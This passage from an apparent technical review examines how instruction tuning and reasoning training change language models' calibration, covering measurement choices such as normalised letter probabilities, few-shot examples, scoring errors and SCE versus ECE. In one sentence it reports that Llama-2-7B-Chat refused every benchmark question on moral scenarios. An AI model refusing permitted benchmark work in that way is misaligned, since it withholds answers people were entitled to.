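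The team compared eight base models with their tuned versions on five such tasks. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose between A and B, and the team measured A's share of the probability on the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. The other version asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and the team used the model's most probable digits. ECE here compares the predicted chance of one outcome, such as a high income, with how often it occurs. A model that overestimates the number of high earners therefore has a high ECE even if its average confidence is reasonable.

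Counting the pairs in which the tuned model has the lower ECE gives:

| Task | Multiple choice | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Employment | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 (1 tie) |
| Change of address | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Travel time to work | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Public health coverage | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 (1 tie) |
| Total | 11 of 40 | 25 of 40 (2 ties) |

With multiple choice, tuning usually made calibration worse. On the income task, base models tended to give probabilities near 0.5 and were underconfident, while tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B went from 7 points underconfident to 22 points overconfident. The tuned Mixtral 8x7B spread its probabilities much more widely than its base model did, even when the description contained only two facts, so it is hard to argue that its greater confidence was justified.

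In all eleven cases where tuning lowered the multiple-choice ECE, accuracy rose by between 5 and 46 percentage points. It rose in only 15 of the other 29. On the health coverage task, for instance, tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.41 to 0.11 and raised its accuracy from 30% to 71%. The model's ability to rank people by their chance of coverage hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.55 before tuning and 0.59 after. The base model seems to have predicted the less common outcome for nearly everyone, and tuning shifted its predictions towards the more common one. The improvement in calibration is real, but it is little evidence of whether the model can tell uncertain cases from clear ones.

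The results for stated probabilities favour tuning more, but some of the base models performed very poorly. In 11 of the 25 cases where tuning lowered ECE, the base model's AUROC was 0.50 or less, so its stated probabilities ranked people no better than chance. On travel time, the base Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.44 each, which is consistent with giving almost everyone a probability near 0 when the outcome applies to 44% of people. Nearly any model that can answer the question sensibly would score better.

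The improvement in Mixtral 8x22B is harder to dismiss. When the model was asked for a probability of employment, tuning lowered its ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 while accuracy stayed level (80% before and 79% after). AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.87, so the base model's probabilities were already informative and the tuned model's were more so. But when the same two models answered in multiple-choice format about the same people, ECE was 0.21 before tuning and 0.38 after. Whether tuning appears to have helped or harmed Mixtral therefore depends on how the question is asked.

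### Training models to reason

A newer form of post-training teaches models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, trying alternatives and correcting themselves. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model reasoned about the question, assessed its confidence and then chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

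The comparison covers two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four sets from the harder multiple-choice tests SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, with 1,000 questions in each. The results on the factual questions are the most useful, because reasoning does little for accuracy there:

| Instruction-tuned → reasoning model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
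| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

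ECE falls in every row even though accuracy falls in four, so the reasoning models must have become less confident. If the Qwen models are overconfident in every bin on NonambigQA, average confidence drops from 81% to 69%.

On the harder tests, much of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. On the maths questions in SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen has an ECE of 0.115, half the 0.230 of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, but its accuracy is also higher, at 59.2% compared with 48.5%. On the same assumption about the bins, both models have an average confidence of about 71%, so almost all of the fall in ECE comes from R1-Distill-Qwen answering more questions correctly.

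Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models are strictly better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full results show a further exception on MMLU-Pro maths, where R1-Distill-Qwen has a worse ECE than the instruction-tuned model (0.105 against 0.094). Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, also have identical figures on all six datasets, so the 36 comparisons may not all be independent. The advantage also depends on the confidence scale. When the models gave a number instead of choosing a level, three of the four reasoning models tested had no better ECE on NonambigQA than their counterparts, though all four still had a higher AUROC.

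The larger limitation is that the comparison includes only tuned models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 was heavily overconfident, choosing one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of TriviaQA questions. Training a model to reason may therefore recover some of the calibration lost in earlier tuning, or avoid the loss, without reaching the base model's calibration.

There is also good evidence that the improvement comes from the text the model writes before it states its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues made R1-Distill-Qwen answer TriviaQA questions without reasoning, its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.150, slightly above the instruction-tuned model's 0.129. When they gave the instruction-tuned GLM-4 three examples of another model's reasoning, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. On a confidence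 scale with words but no numbers, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.169 without reasoning and 0.079 with it.

These results are therefore compatible with other studies' finding that post-training damages the calibration of answer-letter probabilities. Those studies measured the model's confidence right after the question, before it had written anything. A model could be overconfident at that point and become better calibrated by the end of its reasoning.

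More reasoning does not always improve calibration. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues mainly compare long reasoning with ordinary answers, while Lacombe and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning after they had finished, calibration did not reliably improve either.

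*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that a model gets wrong at every level of reasoning effort, and finds that ECE rises with effort, by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals average confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have a positive ECE. Reasoning can therefore make a model more confident in its mistakes, but calibration over all questions could still improve. On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) finds the opposite tendency. Models with long reasoning become less confident as the tasks get harder, while models with short reasoning stay confident even as they miss more solutions.

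Reasoning may lower a model's confidence without lowering it more on the questions the model gets wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyses 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and finds that training models to think makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgements often do not predict whether the answer is correct. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues points the same way. When they removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedging seems to have reduced overconfidence overall without helping the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. Removing the alternatives and corrections from the reasoning did more harm, raising ECE to 0.161 and lowering AUROC to 0.734, which suggests that checking an answer, unlike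 hedging, helps the model judge whether it is correct.

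## Few-shot examples and the form of the answer

Most studies that find a loss of calibration measure confidence by the probability of an answer letter. A low probability may mean that the model is uncertain of its answer, or that it tends to begin with something other than a letter, such as "The". An evaluator cannot tell these cases apart from the chosen letter's probability alone. Solved examples, prompt wording and training all change how often a model begins with a letter, which helps explain why studies disagree.

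### Separating the answer from its format

In the formula of He and colleagues, the probability of an answer is the probability of its format times the probability of the answer given that format. They assume that every response has exactly one format, so the probability of a format is the sum of the probabilities of all responses in it. For the format "start with a letter", that sum is the total probability of the valid letters. Dividing by it gives the normalised letter probability:

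$$p(\ell^*\mid\text{format}) = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell\in L} P(\ell)}$$

where ℓ* is the chosen letter and L the set of valid letters. Normalising therefore removes the format term and leaves only the way the model divides its probability among the options.

This is exact only if every response that begins with a letter token is a letter answer. The token "A" is also an English word, so the probability of starting a response such as "A planet close to the Sun" counts toward option A. Labels such as "(A)" largely avoid the problem because other responses almost never begin with a bracket.

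The choice between raw and normalised probability can reverse a conclusion about tuning. Take an invented base model and its tuned version, both right 70% of the time, and suppose that every question looks the same to them, so that the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the ECE:

| | Probability on letters | Chosen letter's share of that | Raw confidence | Raw gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
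| Base model | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Tuned model | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Tuning cuts the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.15 when it is measured on raw probabilities, but raises it from 0 to 0.15 when the probabilities are normalised. The normalised result better shows whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because the base model's only fault is that it often begins its response with a word other than one of the answers.

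Raw confidence is never higher than normalised confidence, because normalising divides by a number no greater than 1. Through the format term, a low probability of beginning with a letter can therefore make a model look underconfident or hide its overconfidence, but it cannot make a model look overconfident when it isn't. If the tuned model above put only 82% of its probability on letters, its raw confidence would be 0.70 and it would look perfectly calibrated. Raw scoring is therefore a good explanation for results in which tuning seems to improve calibration, but a poor one for a tuned model's high confidence in wrong answers.

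### What solved examples change

He and colleagues tested this on Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and on their tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat respectively. The seven tasks included MMLU, logic puzzles, everyday reasoning, toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. Each model answered both without solved examples and with five, or fewer when the film reviews were too long to fit five in the prompt. The team tried two label formats, "A" and "(A)", and took the raw probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

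On MMLU with plain "A" labels and no examples, the base models, like the invented one, put little probability on the letters and were underconfident. Five examples moved probability onto the letters, and ECE fell clearly. With "(A)" labels, where the prompt already supplies the opening bracket, adding the five examples made much less difference. A bracket contains no information about the subject of the question, so most of the underconfidence must have come from the format.

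The tuned models were overconfident on MMLU with and without examples, with either kind of label. Even without examples, they tended to begin their answers with a letter. Adding examples changed that tendency somewhat but hardly changed their calibration. Averaged over all tasks and both kinds of label, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. The exceptions were individual tasks where the base model was underconfident without examples.

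He and colleagues go further and assume that a base model's choice among the options is already calibrated, so that examples do little more than show it the format. If that were strictly true, normalised confidence without examples would match confidence with five examples. They did not run that test. Their results with "(A)" labels come close to it, and the difference shrank in that case but did not disappear. The largest base model, Llama 2 70B, fitted the assumption best across the tasks. In smaller models, examples probably also improve how the model divides probability among the options.

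The assumption also applies only to answers that begin with a letter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that base models are calibrated when they answer immediately, whether in a few words or in a sentence, but underconfident when they reason first. Normalising removes the probability of choosing a format, but not the effect that the format can have on the answer.

The synthetic training experiment by He and colleagues supports the same division, since training on the opening bracket alone had much the same effect on calibration as solved examples. Supervised training on the bracket lowered accuracy on the practice task from 70% to 63%, so the model benefited from learning the format without getting better at the task. Tuning can therefore teach the format as solved examples do, and this alone may make a tuned model look better calibrated than its base model in a zero-shot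 test.

Newer models give a different picture of zero-shot tests. Besides their MMLU-Pro results, Hu and colleagues report ECE on GPQA without examples and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with three:

| Model | GPQA, no examples | BIG-Bench Hard, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.077 → 0.637 | 0.048 → 0.476 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.046 → 0.597 | 0.022 → 0.325 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.068 → 0.590 | 0.049 → 0.302 |
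| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.183 → 0.347 | 0.102 → 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.133 → 0.484 | 0.097 → 0.384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.058 → 0.320 | 0.025 → 0.198 |

In each cell, the base model's ECE comes before the tuned model's. Every base model has a higher ECE on GPQA than on BIG-Bench Hard, which fits the idea that examples help base models, though the tests also differ in many other ways. Yet even without examples, the base models are far better calibrated than the tuned ones. The Gemma base models had an average confidence of around 40% on GPQA and an accuracy of 30% to 35%, so they were not underconfident. Either the team normalised the probabilities without saying so, or these base models no longer need examples to answer in the expected form. The second explanation is plausible because much recent pre-training data contains questions with answers.

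Other work suggests that examples improve calibration less than accuracy. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) finds that accuracy typically rises with more examples, while ECE, averaged over its datasets, improves only mildly unless the evaluator also corrects the confidences. This resembles what He and colleagues saw in tuned models. Reviewing earlier research, *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024) notes that with fewer than about four examples, accuracy and calibration error can both rise, and that larger models or more than eight examples ease the problem. Because three examples and ten may have different effects, "few-shot" is too vague a description of a calibration test.

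### How far normalising moves the result

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much the choice between raw and normalised probability matters. Their main analysis covers five tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, in five versions of the prompt, which gives 125 combinations, or cells. For each cell, they computed ECE from the raw probability of the chosen label and again from the normalised one.

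The two values differed by 0.149 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.184. The average hides a wide spread, because half the cells moved by less than 0.065 and about a quarter by more than 0.20. The difference also depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Average difference in ECE | Median | Cells above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline wording | 0.135 | 0.028 | 24% |
| Instruction moved before the question | 0.085 | 0.056 | 4% |
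| Three solved examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 52% |
| Different output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 24% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 16% |

The largest difference came from Mistral-7B with the changed output format on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. Its ECE was 0.891 on raw probabilities, among the worst results, and 0.066 on normalised ones, among the best. Since normalising only raises confidence, the raw figure must reflect underconfidence. Mistral was right at least 89% of the time, while its answers had an average raw probability of 0.11 or less.

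Solved examples produced the largest differences, which is surprising because in the study by He and colleagues they made base models more likely to begin with a letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the probability spreads over letters from the solved examples and over words that begin a chain of reasoning. Spreading over letters cannot be the whole explanation, because valid letters stay in the denominator when the evaluator normalises. On the reasoning tests, the prompt with examples also lacks the baseline's instruction to answer with only the letter, but so does the prompt without any explicit instruction, which produced a much smaller difference. Whatever the cause, an evaluator cannot assume that a few examples remove the format term. Reporting the total probability on valid letters would test that assumption.

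These figures give the size of a measurement effect in tuned models. They do not show how much tuning changes calibration, because the main results leave out the collection's base models. In a comparison of a base and a tuned model, the effect could be larger or smaller than 0.149, depending on how much normalising changes each model's result. Still, the average is about as large as some of the calibration losses that other studies attribute to tuning. For instance, Hu and colleagues found that the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.132. A rise of that size is hard to interpret unless the evaluators report which probability they used.

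### When the scorer misses the answer

The form of the answer also affects measured accuracy, and an error in that measurement changes ECE even if the confidences are right. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a severe case on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. With ordinary prompts, their five models averaged between 71% and 90% accuracy. When the prompt asked them to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

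The drop in accuracy came from the scoring, not from a loss of scientific knowledge. The scoring program looked for a letter at the start of the response or alone on a line, but the models began with words such as "Let" or "First" and put the letter inside a sentence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same responses by searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is", they recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to each response and forcing the model to produce one letter recovered 103%, so accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompts. The two methods disagreed only on Qwen2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter many times, causing the phrase search to pick up the wrong one.

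This scoring failure could distort a calibration result just as much. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 in each answer and is right 80% of the time. If the scorer marks only 14% (the average in this experiment) of its answers correct, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.66 and it looks overconfident. An error this large is easy to notice, but a smaller one that affects only the model that more often begins with a sentence could be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

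Another weakness is that the letter's probability at the start of such a response measures what the model would answer before reasoning, while the scorer judges the answer it gives afterwards. Normalising the probability does not correct this mismatch.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, show that smaller scoring errors can favour one version of a model. They measured only accuracy, counting a maths problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On the benchmark Math-500, the base Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 percentage points higher than the tuned model with a standard grader, but only 0.8 points higher with another grader, Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned model's score by 6.4 points and lowered the base model's by 3.6. In a calibration study of the same solutions, the switch alone could have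 shifted the average gap between confidence and accuracy by the same amounts, in opposite directions for the two models.

Their results also depended on solved examples. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the base Llama 3 70B scored 33 points higher than the tuned model when neither was given examples, but only 4 points higher when both were given eight. The tuned model therefore depended on examples more than the base model, the reverse of what He and colleagues found for calibration. The sampling methods may explain part of this. The team tried several different first words for each of the base models' solutions, which can avoid an unhelpful opening, but sampled the tuned models' solutions in the ordinary way.

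### The same checkpoints in different tests

Qwen2.5-7B's ECE rose after tuning in one study and fell in another. Hu and colleagues tested the models on MMLU-Pro with five solved examples and found that ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.451. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found that it fell from 0.173 to 0.066. They gave the models 500 voice-assistant requests and a list of 60 possible intents, such as setting an alarm, but no solved examples. The model wrote the name of an intent, and the team used the probability of its whole output as its confidence.

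In that study, ECE rose after tuning in five of eight pairs and fell in three. The other two improvements were in Qwen2.5-3B (from 0.220 to 0.085) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.396 to 0.329). Ganesh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not generally worsen calibration.

Their measure of confidence, however, includes the whole format term. The probability of a written answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give a confidence of 0.73. Confidence falls further if the model also assigns probability to other wordings of the same answer. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that length affects the measure and that they did not restrict the output to valid intents. Without examples, a base model has little indication of what form the answer should take, so this test could make it look underconfident in the same way as raw letter probabilities. The ECE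 values alone do not show whether that happened. But any such bias would favour the tuned models, and five of the eight still did worse than their base models.

A comparison between Hu and colleagues and the audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee is more informative, because both tested the tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro:

| Tuned model | Study | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
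|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Hu and colleagues | 29.8% | 0.642 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Karmakar and Chatterjee | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hu and colleagues | 43.1% | 0.451 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Karmakar and Chatterjee | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.57 |

The ECE values differ by about 0.14 for both models. If the model is overconfident in every bin, the last column again gives average confidence, which differs by about 0.3. Accuracy is also 14 to 17 points lower in the audit, which partly offsets the difference in confidence when ECE is calculated. With 500 questions per prompt, chance cannot explain gaps this large.

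The tests differ in at least two relevant ways. Hu and colleagues gave five solved examples, while the audit's figures for these models are averages over three prompts with no examples. Hu and colleagues also scored a fixed list of options, whereas the audit extracts a letter from the text the model writes, so a right answer in an unexpected form can be marked wrong. Such errors would lower accuracy and raise ECE, but they would not explain why confidence is also lower.

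Even so, both models are heavily overconfident in both studies. The audit uses normalised probabilities, so a preference for some other opening cannot explain its results. Its lower ECE values are still about 21 times that of the base Gemma-3-4B in the study by Hu and colleagues, and five times that of the base Qwen2.5-7B. These ratios compare results from different tests, and the audit might have given the base models a higher ECE as well. They are therefore stronger evidence that the tuned models' overconfidence is robust than that tuning caused it.

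The missing detail about normalising matters less for Hu and colleagues' comparison than it might seem. If they used raw probabilities, normalising could only raise the tuned models' confidence. It could also raise the base models' confidence and so narrow the gap, but closing the gap would take a large rise. The base Gemma-3-4B had an average confidence of at most 0.30. For normalising to lift that to the tuned version's 0.94, the base model must have put only about a third of its probability on valid answers, even after five solved examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share would have to be below 60%.

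The seven base models in the main MMLU-Pro comparison range in accuracy from 11% to 49%, and each model's average confidence is within about 0.07 of its accuracy. Raw confidence would be unlikely to match accuracy this closely in all seven if the models were putting large and varying amounts of probability on other openings. The format term can explain why some zero-shot tests favour tuned models, but it probably explains little of the loss of calibration that Hu and colleagues found.

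## Answer letters, answer text and sampled answers

Normalising letter probabilities corrects for a model's tendency to start its response with something other than an answer letter, but the confidence measure still depends on the letters. An evaluator can avoid letters by scoring the full text of each option, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. If tuning damages calibration under all three measures, the use of answer letters cannot be the whole cause.

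### What can distort each measure

Answer-letter scoring takes little compute because it needs only one token per question, but a model may be biased towards a letter, or a position in the list, whatever the question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, produced such a bias with a small change to the prompt. They gave tuned models public-opinion questions from OpinionQA and shuffled the options ten times. One version of the prompt showed the answer format with a dummy question whose answer was C. With that prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a response starting with a single letter. Solved examples in a calibration test might have a similar but milder effect if one letter is the correct answer more often than the others.

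Evaluators who score answer letters also have to choose which token to read, because "A" and "A" with a space before it are separate tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares accuracy and ECE under the two choices.

Answer-text scoring multiplies the probabilities of an option's tokens, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

$$\log p(o\mid x)=\sum_{i}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_{<i})$$

Here x is the prompt, o the option and t_i its tokens. A softmax over the options turns the scores into confidences. Each extra token can only lower the product, which puts long options at a disadvantage. An option of three tokens with probability 0.8 each scores 0.51, while one of six such tokens scores 0.26. If these are the only two options, the shorter one gets 66% of the probability only because it is shorter. An option can also score low because the model gives more probability to another wording of the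 same answer, such as "the planet Mercury" instead of "Mercury".

An alternative is to score each option by its least likely token. Both options in the example then score 0.8 and get 50% each. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) introduced this method for another reason. They wanted to emphasise the differences between nearly identical options in some MMLU questions, such as masses of 2.2 × 10¹¹, 10¹⁴, 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ kg.

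Minimum-token scoring can erase a model's preference between options. Suppose four options all begin with "2.2" and differ only in their exponents. The model gives "2.2" a probability of 0.05, then gives the exponents probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In the summed score, the shared opening cancels out and the options get exactly those shares. With minimum-token scoring, "2.2" is the least likely token in every option, so each option gets 0.25.

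Sampling measures confidence without relying on answer letters or fixed wordings. The evaluator draws several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and takes the largest group's share as the confidence in that answer. This share depends on the number of samples, and with a single sample it is always 1. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its confidence in either should be 0.50, but chance usually makes one group larger. The larger group's expected share is 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50.

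Small samples therefore exaggerate the confidence of a model whose answers vary, but not of one that always gives the same answer. In a comparison of base and tuned models, this would tend to make the base model look too confident and so understate the damage from tuning. Mistakes in grouping answers also affect the confidence estimate, as does the sampling temperature. At temperatures below 1, the samples agree more often than the model's probabilities imply.

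### A result that reversed

Oh and Hwang's study is the clearest case of a conclusion that changed with the measurement. They compared seven base models (OLMo-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen) with their tuned versions. They tested the models zero-shot on five tasks: ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, with two options per question). They measured confidence using summed text scores, minimum-token scores and answer letters.

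They also used two metrics, ECE and static calibration error (SCE), which comes from *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. SCE computes a separate calibration error for each class and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_{m,k})-\mathrm{conf}(B_{m,k})\,\big|$$

In a multiple-choice test, the K classes are the positions A, B, C and so on. B_{m,k} contains the questions on which the model's probability for option k falls into bin m. For those questions, conf is the average probability for k, and acc is the share on which k is correct. SCE bins each option separately, whereas all-option ECE pools them.

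The two metrics can move in opposite directions. Take 100 invented two-option questions, with A correct on half of them, and models that have the same confidence in every answer they choose:

| | Chooses A | Chooses B | Confidence | ECE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 times, 43 right | 50 times, 43 right | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model | 60 times, 48 right | 40 times, 38 right | 0.86 | 0 | 0.072 |

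Both models are right 86% of the time. The tuned model's average confidence is also 86%, so its ECE is zero. But tuning has biased it toward A, making it overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers B. These errors cancel in ECE but not in SCE.

Oh and Hwang found a reversal of this kind in real models:

| Confidence from | Metric | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summed text score | ECE | Fell for OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag and for Llama-3-8B on MMLU Humanities |
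| Summed text score | SCE | Rose or barely moved in the same three cases |
| Least likely token | SCE | Fell for Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag (1.25%) and PIQA (2.67%), and for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag (6.08%) and PIQA (6.28%) |
| Letter | SCE | Rose for every model on every task |

The HellaSwag results are more likely to come from the probability the model gives to options it did not choose, which SCE counts and top-answer ECE ignores, than from a preference for certain answer positions. Position probably does not explain them because text-scoring prompts for HellaSwag normally leave out the list of options, so the order of the options cannot affect the scores.

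Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under "stricter analysis conditions", meaning answer letters scored with SCE. They justify this choice partly by reasons that don't depend on the results, namely that letters have no overlapping wording and that SCE counts the confidence in every option. SCE is also arguably the more demanding metric. An option with a probability above 0.5 is always the one the model chooses, so a model with zero SCE, given fine enough bins, is also calibrated in its chosen answers wherever its confidence exceeds 0.5. The example above shows that zero ECE does not guarantee zero SCE.

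However, Oh and Hwang say they concentrated on SCE because it had risen consistently when they used summed text scores. If researchers pick a metric because it gives a uniform result, further uniform results on that metric are weaker evidence. A demanding metric is also not necessarily a better guide to whether calibration improved or worsened. Oh and Hwang analyse only SCE from that point on, so they don't show how ECE would have changed with answer letters. He and colleagues did measure ECE with answer letters, without solved examples, and found that it was lower after tuning on some tasks, though their raw letter probabilities also reflected the answer format.

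Letters are not obviously stricter than text, either. They remove the problem of similar wording, but they introduce letter preferences and require the model to connect each letter with its option. Without solved examples, a weak base model might fail to do that, give each of four letters a probability of about 0.25 and be right about a quarter of the time. Its SCE would then be close to zero, so almost any confidence it gained in tuning would produce a very large relative rise in SCE.

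This matters because Oh and Hwang report changes as percentages of the base model's error. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 100%, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.24, four times as large, counts as 20%. With letters, OLMo-7B had the largest relative rise on every task and the 72B Qwen had the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this stable ranking mainly to differences in tuning data and algorithms, but it could also reflect how small each base model's error was.

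The percentages have no error bars, so the small falls are hard to interpret. If SCE started at 0.10, the largest fall, 6.28%, would be a change of about 0.006. On 2,000 questions with 80% accuracy, the sampling error in accuracy alone is about 0.009. The four falls in minimum-token scoring could therefore be due to chance, and they are poor evidence that tuning improves calibration.

The letter results are harder to attribute to random error, because SCE rose in all 42 of Oh and Hwang's combinations of model and task, with MMLU split into humanities and STEM. A bias common to all letter tests might still produce that pattern. It is also unclear how large the damage is and how much of it comes from a stronger preference for particular letters.

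### When the letter and the written answer differ

Letter scoring picks the answer letter with the highest probability as the first token, even when a tuned model opens with "Sure!" and names its answer a few words later. That letter may have little to do with the answer the model writes.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the two differ. They tested six tuned models on MMLU without solved examples, with an instruction to give only a single letter. A trained classifier then matched each written response to an option:

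| Tuned model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first-token letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Mixtral's most likely letter and its written answer disagree on 9% of the questions, even though the two methods' accuracies are only 0.4 points apart. Some disagreements occur because a model refuses to answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to answer any question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, although an evaluator can always find a most likely letter.

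On the opinion questions, firmer instructions to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. For every model except Mixtral, written answers also changed less than the letters did when the team shuffled the options. This advantage may be exaggerated for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused up to half of these questions, because a model that keeps refusing is consistent whatever the order. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except for Mistral, whose letters and written answers usually matched and were about equally robust.

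Neither paper measures calibration, but the accuracies in the table give a rough estimate of how much the mismatch could affect a calibration result. Suppose an evaluator takes confidence from the letter but grades the written answer instead of the letter. Average confidence stays the same, while accuracy rises by 7.4 points for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 6.1 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and less than 1 for the Mistral and Mixtral models. The gap between average confidence and accuracy changes by the same amount, so a model that looked overconfident would look slightly less so.

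This correction would be noticeable for the smaller Llama 2 models, but it is much too small to explain the ECE increases of more than 0.4 that Hu and colleagues found for Gemma 3, unless the mismatch is far worse in those models. Even if the marking is changed, on half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's questions the letter's probability still measures confidence in an answer that the model did not give.

### A test without letters

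*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests base and tuned models by sampling their answers, with no answer letters or lists of options. It covers models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 evaluations. The questions come from two trivia sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems. Each prompt contains five solved examples that show the model what form its answer should take, such as a few words or a full sentence.

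The team drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. For sentences and trivia, a separate language model extracted the answers or judged which ones had the same meaning. The team then used a smoothed version of ECE to compare the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Tuned models can therefore be overconfident even when no answer letters are used.

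Model size made no clear difference to the base models' calibration, and even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size when models answered with letters. This suggests that some of the calibration error in small base models arises because they find it difficult to answer with letters.

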